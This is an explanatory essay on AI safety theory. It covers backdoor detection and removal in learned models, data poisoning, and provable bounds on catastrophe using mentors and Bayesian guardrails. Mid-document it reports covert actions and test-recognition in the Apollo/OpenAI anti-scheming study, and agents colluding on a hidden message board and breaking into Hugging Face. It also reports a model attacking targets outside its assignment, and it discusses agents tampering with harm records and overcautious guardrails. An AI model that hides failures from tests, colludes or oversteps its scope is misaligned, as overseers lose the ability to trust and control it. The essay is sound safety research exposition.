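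The class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable under cryptographic assumptions that include indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that any two with the same behaviour look alike. The proof uses a backdoor so rare that a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, but a polynomial-time defender can barely do better than chance.

Decision trees are a more hopeful case. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose inputs are uniformly random, the tree has 1,000 leaves, and ε is one in a trillion. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 with probability $2^{-20}$, so the chance of ending at depth 20 or more is at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-20}$, or about 0.1%. Suppose the trigger ends at depth *a* in the original tree and depth *b* in the backdoored one.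 Every input with the same answers as the trigger along both paths also gets different results from the two trees. These inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs, and their share may not exceed ε, so *a* + *b* must be at least 40. Since *a* is almost always below 20, *b* is almost always above 20. The defender can therefore flag every input that goes that deep in the backdoored tree, with an error rate of about 0.1%.

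This check takes no longer than running the tree once, so it is much faster than learning the tree. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it is based on how the function computed its answer. The obvious analogue for logical formulas flags inputs that produce unusual signals inside the formula. It fails on a backdoored formula that Thomas Read found, in which every signal pattern at every gate is common. A defender might have to rewrite the formula to expose the anomaly.

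### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In the game, the trigger is random, whereas a real attacker would choose when to attack. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but assume that the data comes from nature. They aim to remove any backdoor without checking whether there is one. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

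The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program for adding whole numbers modulo *n* is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, we pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then use it to add the two results. Each of these three calls is wrong about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating the process with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

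An attacker would not scatter the errors at random, so Goldwasser and colleagues make every query look like an ordinary input. Suppose a model predicts a power line's temperature from 100 meter readings, and the true relationship is close to linear. The operator wants a trustworthy prediction for one set of readings, $x^*$. The method draws a random point $x$ and a second point $x'$ on the line from $x^*$ through $x$. It gets the model's predictions at both points, then extends the line through those predictions back to $x^*$ to estimate the temperature there. It repeats this several times and takes the median of the estimates.

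The method chooses $x'$ so that each point in the pair, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all possible readings. If an attacker has corrupted 1% of the model's answers, both answers in a pair are uncorrupted at least 98% of the time, whichever $x^*$ the attacker is targeting. The number of queries does not grow with the number of readings, and the method needs no labelled data. Training a new linear model would take examples at least in proportion to the number of readings.

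The disadvantage is a loss of precision, because extending the line magnifies small errors. The theorem requires the model's sound answers to be 20*n* times as precise as the final one, where *n* is the number of readings. With 100 readings, the model's answers must usually be within 1/2,000 of a degree for the final answer to be within one degree. The requirement is much stricter for curved relationships. For a quadratic relationship and 100 readings, the constants in the proof require answers about four billion times as precise as the result. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for a closely related task, a loss that grows this way with the number of readings is unavoidable.

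A second method cleans a whole model at once. It applies when inputs are uniformly random on-off signals and the true function is close to a weighted sum of parity patterns, each recording whether an even or odd number of certain signals are on. Every weight in the sum must be either zero or at least τ in size. The method queries the suspect model to find which patterns have large weights, discards the model, and then estimates those weights from trusted data.

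An attacker can't tamper with the list of patterns without making the model noticeably less accurate. Let *h* be the weighted sum and *f* the suspect model, and suppose each has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon_0$. If $\hat h(S)$ and $\hat f(S)$ are their weights on pattern *S*, then

$$\sum_S \big(\hat f(S) - \hat h(S)\big)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - h(x))^2\big] \le 4\varepsilon_0$$

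No single weight can therefore differ by more than $2\sqrt{\varepsilon_0}$, which is at most τ/3 when $\varepsilon_0 \le (\tau/6)^2$. In the suspect model, patterns that belong on the list have a weight of at least 2τ/3, and all others have at most τ/3. So every model that meets the accuracy requirement gives the same list, and the cleaned model is essentially the same whether or not there was a backdoor.

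The operator can check the suspect model's accuracy with a modest sample, but the assumption about the true answers is harder to verify. Some such assumption is necessary. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if nothing is known about the data distribution, querying a suspect model offers no general advantage over learning from random examples. The same holds if the true answers have no structure, because an answer about one input then gives no information about any other. Nobody has shown that the tasks modern language models perform have the structure these methods need.

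Cleaning also does nothing about a naturally occurring danger. Suppose line temperature is linear in the readings except in one situation in a million, where it jumps and the line fails. Both methods return the linear rule, which ignores the exception. If an honest supplier had trained the model to handle that situation correctly, cleaning would remove that ability too, because the method cannot distinguish a useful exception from a malicious one.

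### Backdoors that enter through training data

The theory is different when an attacker corrupts the training data instead of supplying a finished model. Under the assumptions in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), learning a classifier that resists backdoors is equivalent to identifying and deleting the corrupted examples, so a defender in that setting has to detect them.

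Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker can use poisoned data to install a trigger rule that nobody else could work out. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise, and suppose that *V* influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training succeeds, the finished model misbehaves on triggers and behaves well on other inputs. Checking whether it misbehaves on *x* is then a way of computing *V*(*x*), so the attacker's training procedure has learned the rule from examples. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the share of triggers on which the model fails to misbehave, and $\varepsilon_0$ the share of other inputs on which it misbehaves. The learned rule *h* has an error of at most

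$$\Pr[h(x) \ne V(x)] \;\le\; \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x) = 1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x) = 0]$$

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and recover the rule equally well, so poisoned labels cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. A secret key does not change this, because the key can affect the model's weights only through the labels, and a defender who sees the whole input would see any key supplied in it.

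Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. One trigger rule depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with the same number of examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule depended on all 16 numbers, through secret weights. On this rule, attackers and defenders both stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance. The attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, but they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. In three published attacks, attackers and defenders again had similar accuracies, at 79% to 90% for attackers and 80% to 88% for defenders.

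The defender still has to get the examples. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten phrases that all had to appear in the text. When there were one or two phrases, defenders who used an existing method to search the model for likely triggers did as well as defenders with correct labels. With ten, most of the defenders who searched failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. Kaneko notes that real examples come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from analysis after an incident. On the grid, the first example might come from analysing the collapse.

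The result also covers only what enters through the labels. It doesn't apply to an attacker who can alter the model in other ways, which is how all the known cryptographic backdoors are inserted.

### Would ordinary training hide a failure this well?

An operator who trusts everyone involved in building the system might still worry that training could produce such a failure by accident. Christiano and colleagues used backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it sees signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. In this analogy, *f* is the cooperative model, $f^*$ is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input that shows the model it is no longer in training.

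They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation used in their proof. Bogdanov and colleagues give two reasons to agree. Cryptographic schemes are usually rigid, so small changes can destroy their security, and they rely on exact arithmetic that neural networks do not easily express. Kaneko's experiment with the harder rule provides some direct evidence, since standard training failed to install the rule even when an attacker supplied the labels.

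Developers also know much more than the defender in the game, because they have the training data and can study the whole training process. In the hardest case that Christiano and colleagues construct, a defender who knew the secret used to build the function could easily spot the trigger. It is unclear whether a training record would reveal as much about a failure that nobody planned.

However, Christiano and colleagues find it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense. Researchers still struggle to work out what the parts of a trained network do, even though nobody tried to scramble it. Bogdanov and colleagues show that every network in their restricted class, including honestly trained ones, contains pairs of different inputs that it maps to almost the same output and that no efficient algorithm can find. These pairs need not be dangerous, and most modern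 systems fall outside the class, but the result shows that inputs can be impossible to find efficiently even when nobody has hidden them.

The game is also easier for the defender than the real case in one respect, because its trigger is random, while a deceptive model's trigger would depend on how the model itself distinguishes training from use. Defences that relearn the function from examples may therefore fail against a deceptive model, since the same learning process could produce the same deception again. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences that detect the part of the model that recognises training.

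On this evidence, a failure seems unlikely to be cryptographically hidden from every efficient test by accident. But developers will miss any failure that the tests they actually run don't reveal, and a model that can recognise those tests could hide a failure from them without cryptography.

### What tests and incidents have found

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured how often models took covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to a task. Training against such behaviour reduced the rate from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and they took fewer covert actions when they did.

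The original failures were not rare, and recognising them did not take much effort. Even at a failure rate of 0.4%, about 750 trials would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But part of the improvement may come from models recognising the tests, so the rate in real use could be higher. To the extent that models do this, the remaining failures are hidden from the tests, and the researchers could see this only because the models wrote down their reasoning.

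The incidents of 2026 involved more serious actions. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

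This failure was common, involving more than half of the agents, and a break-in is easy to recognise. Still, the people running the evaluation did not notice it for a time. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) and press coverage, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

UK AISI found a similar tendency before release by running repeated simulations, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. With OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At these rates, nine runs would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour in Astra, and 47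 in Sol. Later in September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in OpenAI's own tests, and that the company had dropped the planned release.

None of these failures needed anything like a cryptographic backdoor, and most were common enough to find with modest testing. That is partly because people can report only the failures they find.

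## Can the chance of catastrophe be bounded directly?

One can make catastrophe part of the learning problem, rather than test a finished system for failures, and look for a learner whose total chance of causing a catastrophe is provably small. Christiano proposed a model of this kind in 2016. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of what it observed and did and a reward between 0 and 1. A single catastrophic transcript in the real world counts as complete failure. Christiano judges the agent by its probability of catastrophe and by its total reward if there is none. He compares that reward with what the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) could earn without ever making a catastrophic decision.

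Christiano's solution is an oracle, a judge that labels transcripts as catastrophic or not. The agent has to learn about disasters without experiencing any, which looks impossible, but the oracle can label invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent has any control over the grid. There is no time to consult the oracle during real episodes. It should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision after observations that could plausibly occur.

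The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the world does. A reader pointed out that this is a strong assumption. If the oracle judged only outcomes and the world could do anything, some world would produce a disaster regardless of the agent's actions. The oracle must therefore also judge the agent's decisions, or there must be limits on what the world can do.

With unlimited calls to the oracle, the developers can run the agent in every possible environment before each episode. If it causes a catastrophe in any of them, they add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. A competent learner needs only a limited number of these corrections. The method works however rare the dangerous situations are, because it checks every situation regardless of how often it occurs. But the search would take far too long. If a grid decision depends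 on 100 on-off signals, there are about 10^30 situations, and checking a billion a second would take 40 trillion years.

Christiano suggested replacing the full search with a second AI system that acts as the environment and earns a reward for each catastrophe it provokes. The agent moves on to a real episode once this adversary has failed several times in a row. He saw serious problems with the idea and did not think it could work on its own. For example, an efficient adversary would miss a cryptographic backdoor. The oracle could also fail. A person may be good enough to judge a weak system, but a powerful system might do catastrophic things that look harmless, so Christiano wanted the judge to be a combination of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training.

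### Why the total risk has to shrink

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the oracle with a mentor whom the agent can ask for help while it acts. In round *t* the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that there has been none so far. The chance of getting through all *T* rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the agent's regret is

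$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

An ordinary regret bound lets total regret grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of decisions, *T*. Suppose an agent makes √*T* mistakes, each with a 1% risk of collapsing the grid. In a million decisions it makes 1,000 mistakes, and the grid's chance of surviving them all is about one in 23,000. Over 100 million decisions its error rate is ten times lower, but it makes 10,000 mistakes and the grid's chance of survival is less than one in 10^43.

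Plaut and colleagues therefore require $R_T$ itself to shrink towards zero as *T* grows. *T* is the planned number of rounds, and the agent sets its level of caution with *T* in mind, so an agent built for a longer run has to take less risk in total. Within a single run, the total can't fall, because the agent can't take back a risk it has already taken.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor. To make that information useful in new situations, Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. For some constant *L* and any two inputs *x* and *x′*,

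$$\big|\,\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\,\big| \;\le\; L\,\|x - x'\|$$

So if the agent faces *x* and does what the mentor would do at *x′*, its chance of survival falls by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x′*.

### When a few questions are not enough

These assumptions alone don't guarantee that the agent avoids catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than *T*, the worst-case regret tends to 1. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows *L* and every input in advance.

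The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into *f* equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it lowers the chance of survival by *L*/(2*f*). Answers about one section give the agent no information about the others, so it can only guess in sections where it hasn't asked.

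The number of sections must be larger than the number of questions, or the agent could ask about every section. It must also be smaller than *T*, because with *T* sections each mistake would be so small that, when *L* = 1, the agent would have about a 61% chance of surviving even if it were wrong every time.

If *L* is 1 and the agent may ask 1,000 questions in a million decisions, the proof uses about 32,000 sections. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most about one in 63,000, but the agent guesses wrong nearly half a million times, so its chance of survival is about 2%. With 10,000 questions in 100 million decisions, its chance of survival is about four in a million.

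### Asking about unfamiliar situations

The agent fails here because the mentor's policy is a long list of unrelated coin tosses, which can be learned only by asking about each one. Plaut and colleagues assume for their positive result that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that an ordinary learner could learn this class if catastrophes were impossible.

The class must therefore meet one of two conditions. The first is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary choosing the inputs can force on the best learner when some rule in the class is right. The second is a finite VC dimension together with smooth inputs, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. Rules that open a breaker above some fixed load have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone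 dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing loads in the range where the learner is still unsure. The theorem applies to these rules only if the inputs are smooth.

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a check for unfamiliar inputs. The learner is a version of Hedge, a standard method that gives each policy a weight. In occasional random rounds, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. In other rounds, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and proposes that policy's action. The agent then compares the current input with earlier ones where it saw the mentor choose the same action. If none is within a distance *r*, it queries the mentor.

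Suppose the only input is a power line's load, as a percentage of capacity, and the mentor opens the breaker above 80%. Let *r* be 5 percentage points.

- At 50%, the agent has no examples, so it asks. The mentor leaves the breaker shut.
- At 53%, the learner proposes leaving it shut. The mentor did this at 50%, so the agent goes ahead alone.
- At 78%, the learner proposes the same, but the nearest example is 28 points away. The agent asks, and the mentor again leaves the breaker shut.
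- At 82%, the learner has not yet found the threshold and proposes leaving the breaker shut. The example at 78% is only four points away, so the agent does this. The mentor would have opened the breaker.
- At 95%, the learner makes the same proposal. The nearest example is 17 points away, so the agent asks, and the mentor opens the breaker.

The check prevented the dangerous mistake at 95% but allowed the smaller one at 82%. Whenever the agent chooses differently from the mentor, the mentor has made the agent's choice at some input within *r*. By local generalization, the mistake lowers the chance of survival by at most *Lr*. If *L* is 0.001 per point, the mistake at 82% lowers that chance by at most 0.4%. The agent's total extra risk is at most *Lr* times the number of mistakes, which Hedge limits.

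A smaller *r* makes each mistake less dangerous but also makes more inputs unfamiliar, so the agent asks more often. Let *n* be the number of measurements that describe an input and *d* the dimension of the policy class. With the best balance that Plaut and colleagues found, the expected regret is

$$O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\; T^{-1/(2n+1)} \log T\right)$$

and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. The regret and the share of rounds with a question both tend to zero, but they do so very slowly if *n* is large. For a million decisions, leaving out constants and logarithms, the formulas give these figures:

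| Measurements (*n*) | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 |
| 100 | 93% | 966,000 |

With ten measurements, it would take 10^42 decisions to bring the regret figure down to 1%. So many are needed because the agent must have examples close to every situation it might meet. For one measurement between 0 and 100 and an *r* of 5 points, about 20 examples of each action are enough. For ten such measurements, there are 20^10, or about 10 trillion, combinations. The number of decisions needed depends on the number of dimensions in whatever description makes similarity meaningful, which could be smaller than the number of measurements.

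The learner also needs a very large amount of computation, because it keeps a weight for each policy on a finite list that approximates the whole class. For weighted votes over 20 meter readings, which have a VC dimension of 21, the formula for the list's length gives up to about 10^157 policies for a million decisions. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a faster algorithm exists.

### Traps

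So far the agent has only had to survive. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) also want it to earn a high reward, in a world that its actions change and that nobody can reset. In their example, an agent without help can't tell which of two untried actions leads to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and which leads to "Hell", where they are low forever.

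Some earlier guarantees avoid this difficulty by comparing the agent's performance with the best it could achieve from its current state. An agent in Hell counts as a success because no action there would earn more. The theory of bounded rationality that requires an agent to test every hypothesis would also count such an agent as a success. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state, let each follow its own path, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is *T* − 1.

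With regret defined this way, if total regret grows more slowly than *T*, the probability *q* of falling into a trap at the start must tend to zero, because such a trap adds about *qT* to the average regret. A trap near the end of the run adds little regret, however, so the operator should choose a *T* that covers the whole period that matters.

The proof reuses the algorithm that avoids catastrophe. If an algorithm's total extra risk over all rounds is at most *R* for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, then its regret in reward is at most (*T* + 1)*R*. Roughly, *R* limits how far the agent's path can drift from the mentor's, and that drift can reduce reward by at most one unit per round. The final regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a million decisions, this expression is about 32,000 with one measurement (*n* = 1) and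 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

By their account, a 2019 method by Vanessa Kosoy could already handle traps with a mentor's help, but only with a finite number of states and hypotheses. Her agent could eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor took only safe actions and had some chance of taking the best one.

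These results still assume realizability, as Plaut and colleagues acknowledge, because the mentor's policy must belong to the class that the agent knows. This condition seems much easier to meet than having a correct model of the world. An experienced operator might follow fairly simple rules on a grid that nobody could model completely. But the theorems also assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, and a person who gets tired or changes their mind may give answers that no policy in the class would produce.

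### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

Another option is a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action an AI system proposes and blocks those that are too dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on the true risk. They consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' risk estimates may understate the risk, because the wrong theories can outweigh the correct one. Using the highest estimate avoids this, but a large enough set will always include a theory that predicts disaster. So Bengio and colleagues use the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible given the evidence.

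The first step is to show that the true hypothesis is unlikely to lose much of its credibility. Let $P(i^*)$ be its prior weight. Misleading data can lower its posterior for a while, but one divided by that posterior never rises on average. It therefore behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, where the chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 100 is at most 1%. By the same reasoning, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$.

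They then rank the hypotheses by posterior and make a shortlist. A hypothesis is on it if its posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is less than $\delta P(i^*)$, the truth stays on the shortlist throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, for every round *t* and every situation and proposed action $x_t$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid i^*, x_t) \;\le\; \max_{i\,\in\,\text{shortlist}} P(\text{harm} \mid i, x_t)$$

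The data need not be independent or come from a fixed distribution. If they meet both conditions, a simpler bound uses only the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. But that bound holds only once there is enough data, and the theorem doesn't give the amount.

Only one expert, with a prior weight of one in a million, predicted the collapse that ordinary Bayesian prediction allowed. The shortlist would have prevented it. With δ at 1%, α must be below one in 100 million, which is low enough to keep this expert on the shortlist. The highest estimate is then 100%, so the guardrail blocks the action.

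However, the guardrail may block almost everything. With α this low, the shortlist could contain 100 million hypotheses. To stay within the grid's limit of about one in 100 million per decision, the guardrail has to block any action whose risk exceeds that limit under even one of them.

Bengio and colleagues saw this overcaution in a small experiment. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a certain level set off an explosion that killed the agent. There were 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so a δ of 5% would require an α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the hypotheses.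 Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many deaths when it accepted risks of up to 10% per action, since taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each is fatal 93% of the time.

### If the truth is not among the hypotheses

The true hypothesis was always among the 1,024, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is missing. In that case $P(i^*)$ is zero and no positive α is small enough, so the bound again depends on realizability. Even when the true hypothesis is included, nobody knows its prior weight, so developers have to guess α. If they set it too high, they get no warning that the guarantee no longer applies.

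With independent data, the posterior still settles on the hypotheses closest to the truth, but this doesn't preserve the bound on harm. Suppose collapse has a true probability of one in a million per decision, and each decision also involves an unrelated event with a probability of 50%. One hypothesis errs only on collapse, which it puts at one in a billion, and another errs only on the common event, which it puts at 51%. By expected extra log loss, the first is more than 30 times closer to the truth, so the posterior will favour it, even though it understates the risk of collapse by a factor of 1,000.

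Bengio and colleagues would like to find bounds that need only partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before they make a risky decision. No single hypothesis would then have to describe the whole world correctly. They list finding such bounds as an open problem.

### Mentors, similarity and adversaries

The mentor may not recognise the danger. Suppose the mentor doesn't know that the grid will collapse if two meters both read above a red line. The agent asks for help when it first meets this situation, copies the mentor's answer, and the grid collapses. Its regret is zero, because the mentor would have done no better. Plaut and colleagues' theorem therefore offers no protection from failures that are too hard for any available mentor to recognise. They reasonably think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that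 it may be better to avoid an application for which no such mentor exists.

The guardrail has to learn what counts as harm from data, and Bengio and colleagues leave how to produce that data to future work. They do consider an agent that tampers with the records. While the records are accurate, no data can distinguish a hypothesis about harm from one about *recorded* harm. If α is small enough, both hypotheses stay on the shortlist until the first false record. The guardrail can therefore block the first attempt at tampering if the correct hypothesis counts tampering as harm. If an attempt succeeds, later data will favour the wrong hypothesis.

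Similar inputs may also carry very different risks. An agent with a good mentor can handle a rare danger that looks unusual, because it will ask for help. But two readings just above the red line look almost the same as two just below it. If the meters are precise to 0.1 points and the mentor's usual action becomes fatal as soon as both cross the line, *L* must be at least 10 per point. Keeping the risk from a mistake below 1% would require an *r* of 0.001 points, so the agent would have to ask about every new combination of readings.

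Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical version of this objection. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the two cases would represent them as dissimilar. The agent doesn't need to know that description or *L*, but it does need an accurate measure of how far each new case is from earlier ones. Someone would have to build the 3 mm threshold into that measure, and nobody could do that for an unknown danger. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, no agent that rarely asks for help could be safe in general, even with smooth inputs and a policy class of finite VC dimension.

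Both approaches offer some protection against an adversary. If the policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension, the mentor theorem holds even when an adversary chooses each input in response to everything the agent has done, so an attacker who can create dangerous situations at will can't push the agent's extra risk above the bound. But the theorem assumes the agent measures distances perfectly. A real agent would need a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and Plaut and colleagues call perfect detection a major open problem. An attacker could look for dangerous inputs that the detector classifies as familiar.

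The Bayesian bound likewise covers every action that a hostile agent might propose, but only if the guardrail uses exact posteriors. Computing these is infeasible for any realistic set of hypotheses, so Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate them with neural networks. If the network wrongly approves one dangerous action in a million, an agent that searches through ten million such actions will, on average, find ten that the network approves. Bengio and colleagues list how to stop agents from finding such loopholes as another open problem.

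The network itself might also learn to hide harm. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that training can make this unlikely. Their predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior from a fixed dataset and is never rewarded for how its predictions affect the world. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would raise the odds of harm too much, so a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They argue that very few of the predictors training could produce would do this, and that nothing in the training favours those few. Under these assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

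The guarantees define safety relative to the posterior, which may be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. They also don't cover honest mistakes, misuse by people, or any harm that could come about by chance rather than through many coordinated errors. If one bad decision can destroy a grid, a single honest underestimate of the risk would be enough to cause a collapse.

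## Are stronger guarantees realistically available?

The theorems that do bound catastrophe require a trustworthy mentor or a true hypothesis on the learner's list. Without either, a guarantee against efficiently detectable errors is close to the strongest anyone can realistically have about prediction in an unrestricted world, where nobody can say in advance what might happen. In the worst case, it is also the strongest realistic guarantee for judging a finished model that somebody else trained. Even then, stronger guarantees are available for some systems that engineers design from the start to be checkable.

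### Prediction in an unrestricted world

The best argument for this view is that a bounded overseer can't act on a difference it can't compute. Suppose the grid's predictor passes every efficient test with tolerance ε but is still wrong in some way that no such test exposes. An operator who acts on its predictions still does nearly as well as any competing rule that the tests cover. Those rules can include ones that consult a better predictor, as long as running it fits within the computational budget, and the operator couldn't have used a predictor that exceeds the budget anyway.

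This offers little protection against a grid collapse unless ε is very small. The argument also covers only what the operator can achieve on average by reacting to predictions. An operator who can't tell which transformers will explode in a heatwave can still put blast walls around all of them. Whether to build them depends partly on the most damage an explosion could do, which may be much easier to find out than the probability of each explosion.

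### Hypotheses that leave most of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, is a theory of learning based on limits of this kind. The usual alternative to assuming realizability is an agnostic guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best policy in a fixed class. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) points out that such guarantees are hard to get for anything beyond simple prediction. In the bandit setting, where a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the result of that choice, the regret grows as the square root of the number of policies. With a million policies and a million decisions, each worth at most 1, the bound is about a million, ignoring constants, which is no lower than the most the learner could lose anyway.

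An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes the environment only in part, using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains the idea with two urns. One holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other holds an unknown mixture. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour gives red a probability of 50% in both. Someone using a credal set (a closed, convex set of distributions) could say that the chance of red from the unknown urn is between 30% and 70%. The expected payoff of a bet that pays $1 on red is 50 cents with the known urn but could be as low as 30 cents with the unknown one, so someone who maximises the worst-case expected payoff picks the known urn.

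Kosoy and Pathak turn this into a learning problem. Each hypothesis *h* gives a credal set *h*(*x*) for every action *x*. In each round, the learner picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis $h^*$ allows, and chance draws an outcome *y* from it. If *r* is the reward, the benchmark and the regret are

$$V^* = \max_x\, \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[r(x,y)\big], \qquad R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big]$$

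Suppose the grid can run at full or reduced output. Full output earns 1 on a normal day and 0 on a day with a blackout. The true hypothesis specifies only that the chance of a blackout at full output is between 0 and 30%. Reduced output earns 0.9 and never causes a blackout. In the worst case, full output earns 0.7 a day on average and reduced output earns 0.9, so $V^*$ is 0.9. If the chance of a blackout is really 1%, full output would earn 0.99 a day on average, but the guarantee still compares the learner only with 0.9.

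This approach weakens realizability without removing it, because some hypothesis in the class must still be true. But a true partial description is much easier to find than a complete one. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) includes hypotheses that specify one action in each situation and predict nothing about the other actions. Even for the specified action, such a hypothesis gives only a lower bound on the expected sum of the reward and a score for the next situation. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but its worst case is so bad that any policy meets the benchmark.

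### How an infra-Bayesian learner explores

Kosoy and Pathak prove that a polynomial-time learner can keep regret to about √*T* when the hypotheses are linear constraints on average outcomes, and that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard. They first describe a simpler learner that repeats one action for a block of *n* rounds and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√*n*. For each action, it also keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible. The region starts tiny, and the learner enlarges it whenever a block's average falls outside.

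Before each block, the learner looks for an action for which the region contains no possible outcome yet, and tries it. If there is none, it takes the action with the best worst case in the region. The number of enlargements grows only as log *n*, so apart from logarithms the regret is about

$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where the first term comes from blocks spent learning and the second from noise. For a million decisions and blocks of 10,000, this comes to 20,000.

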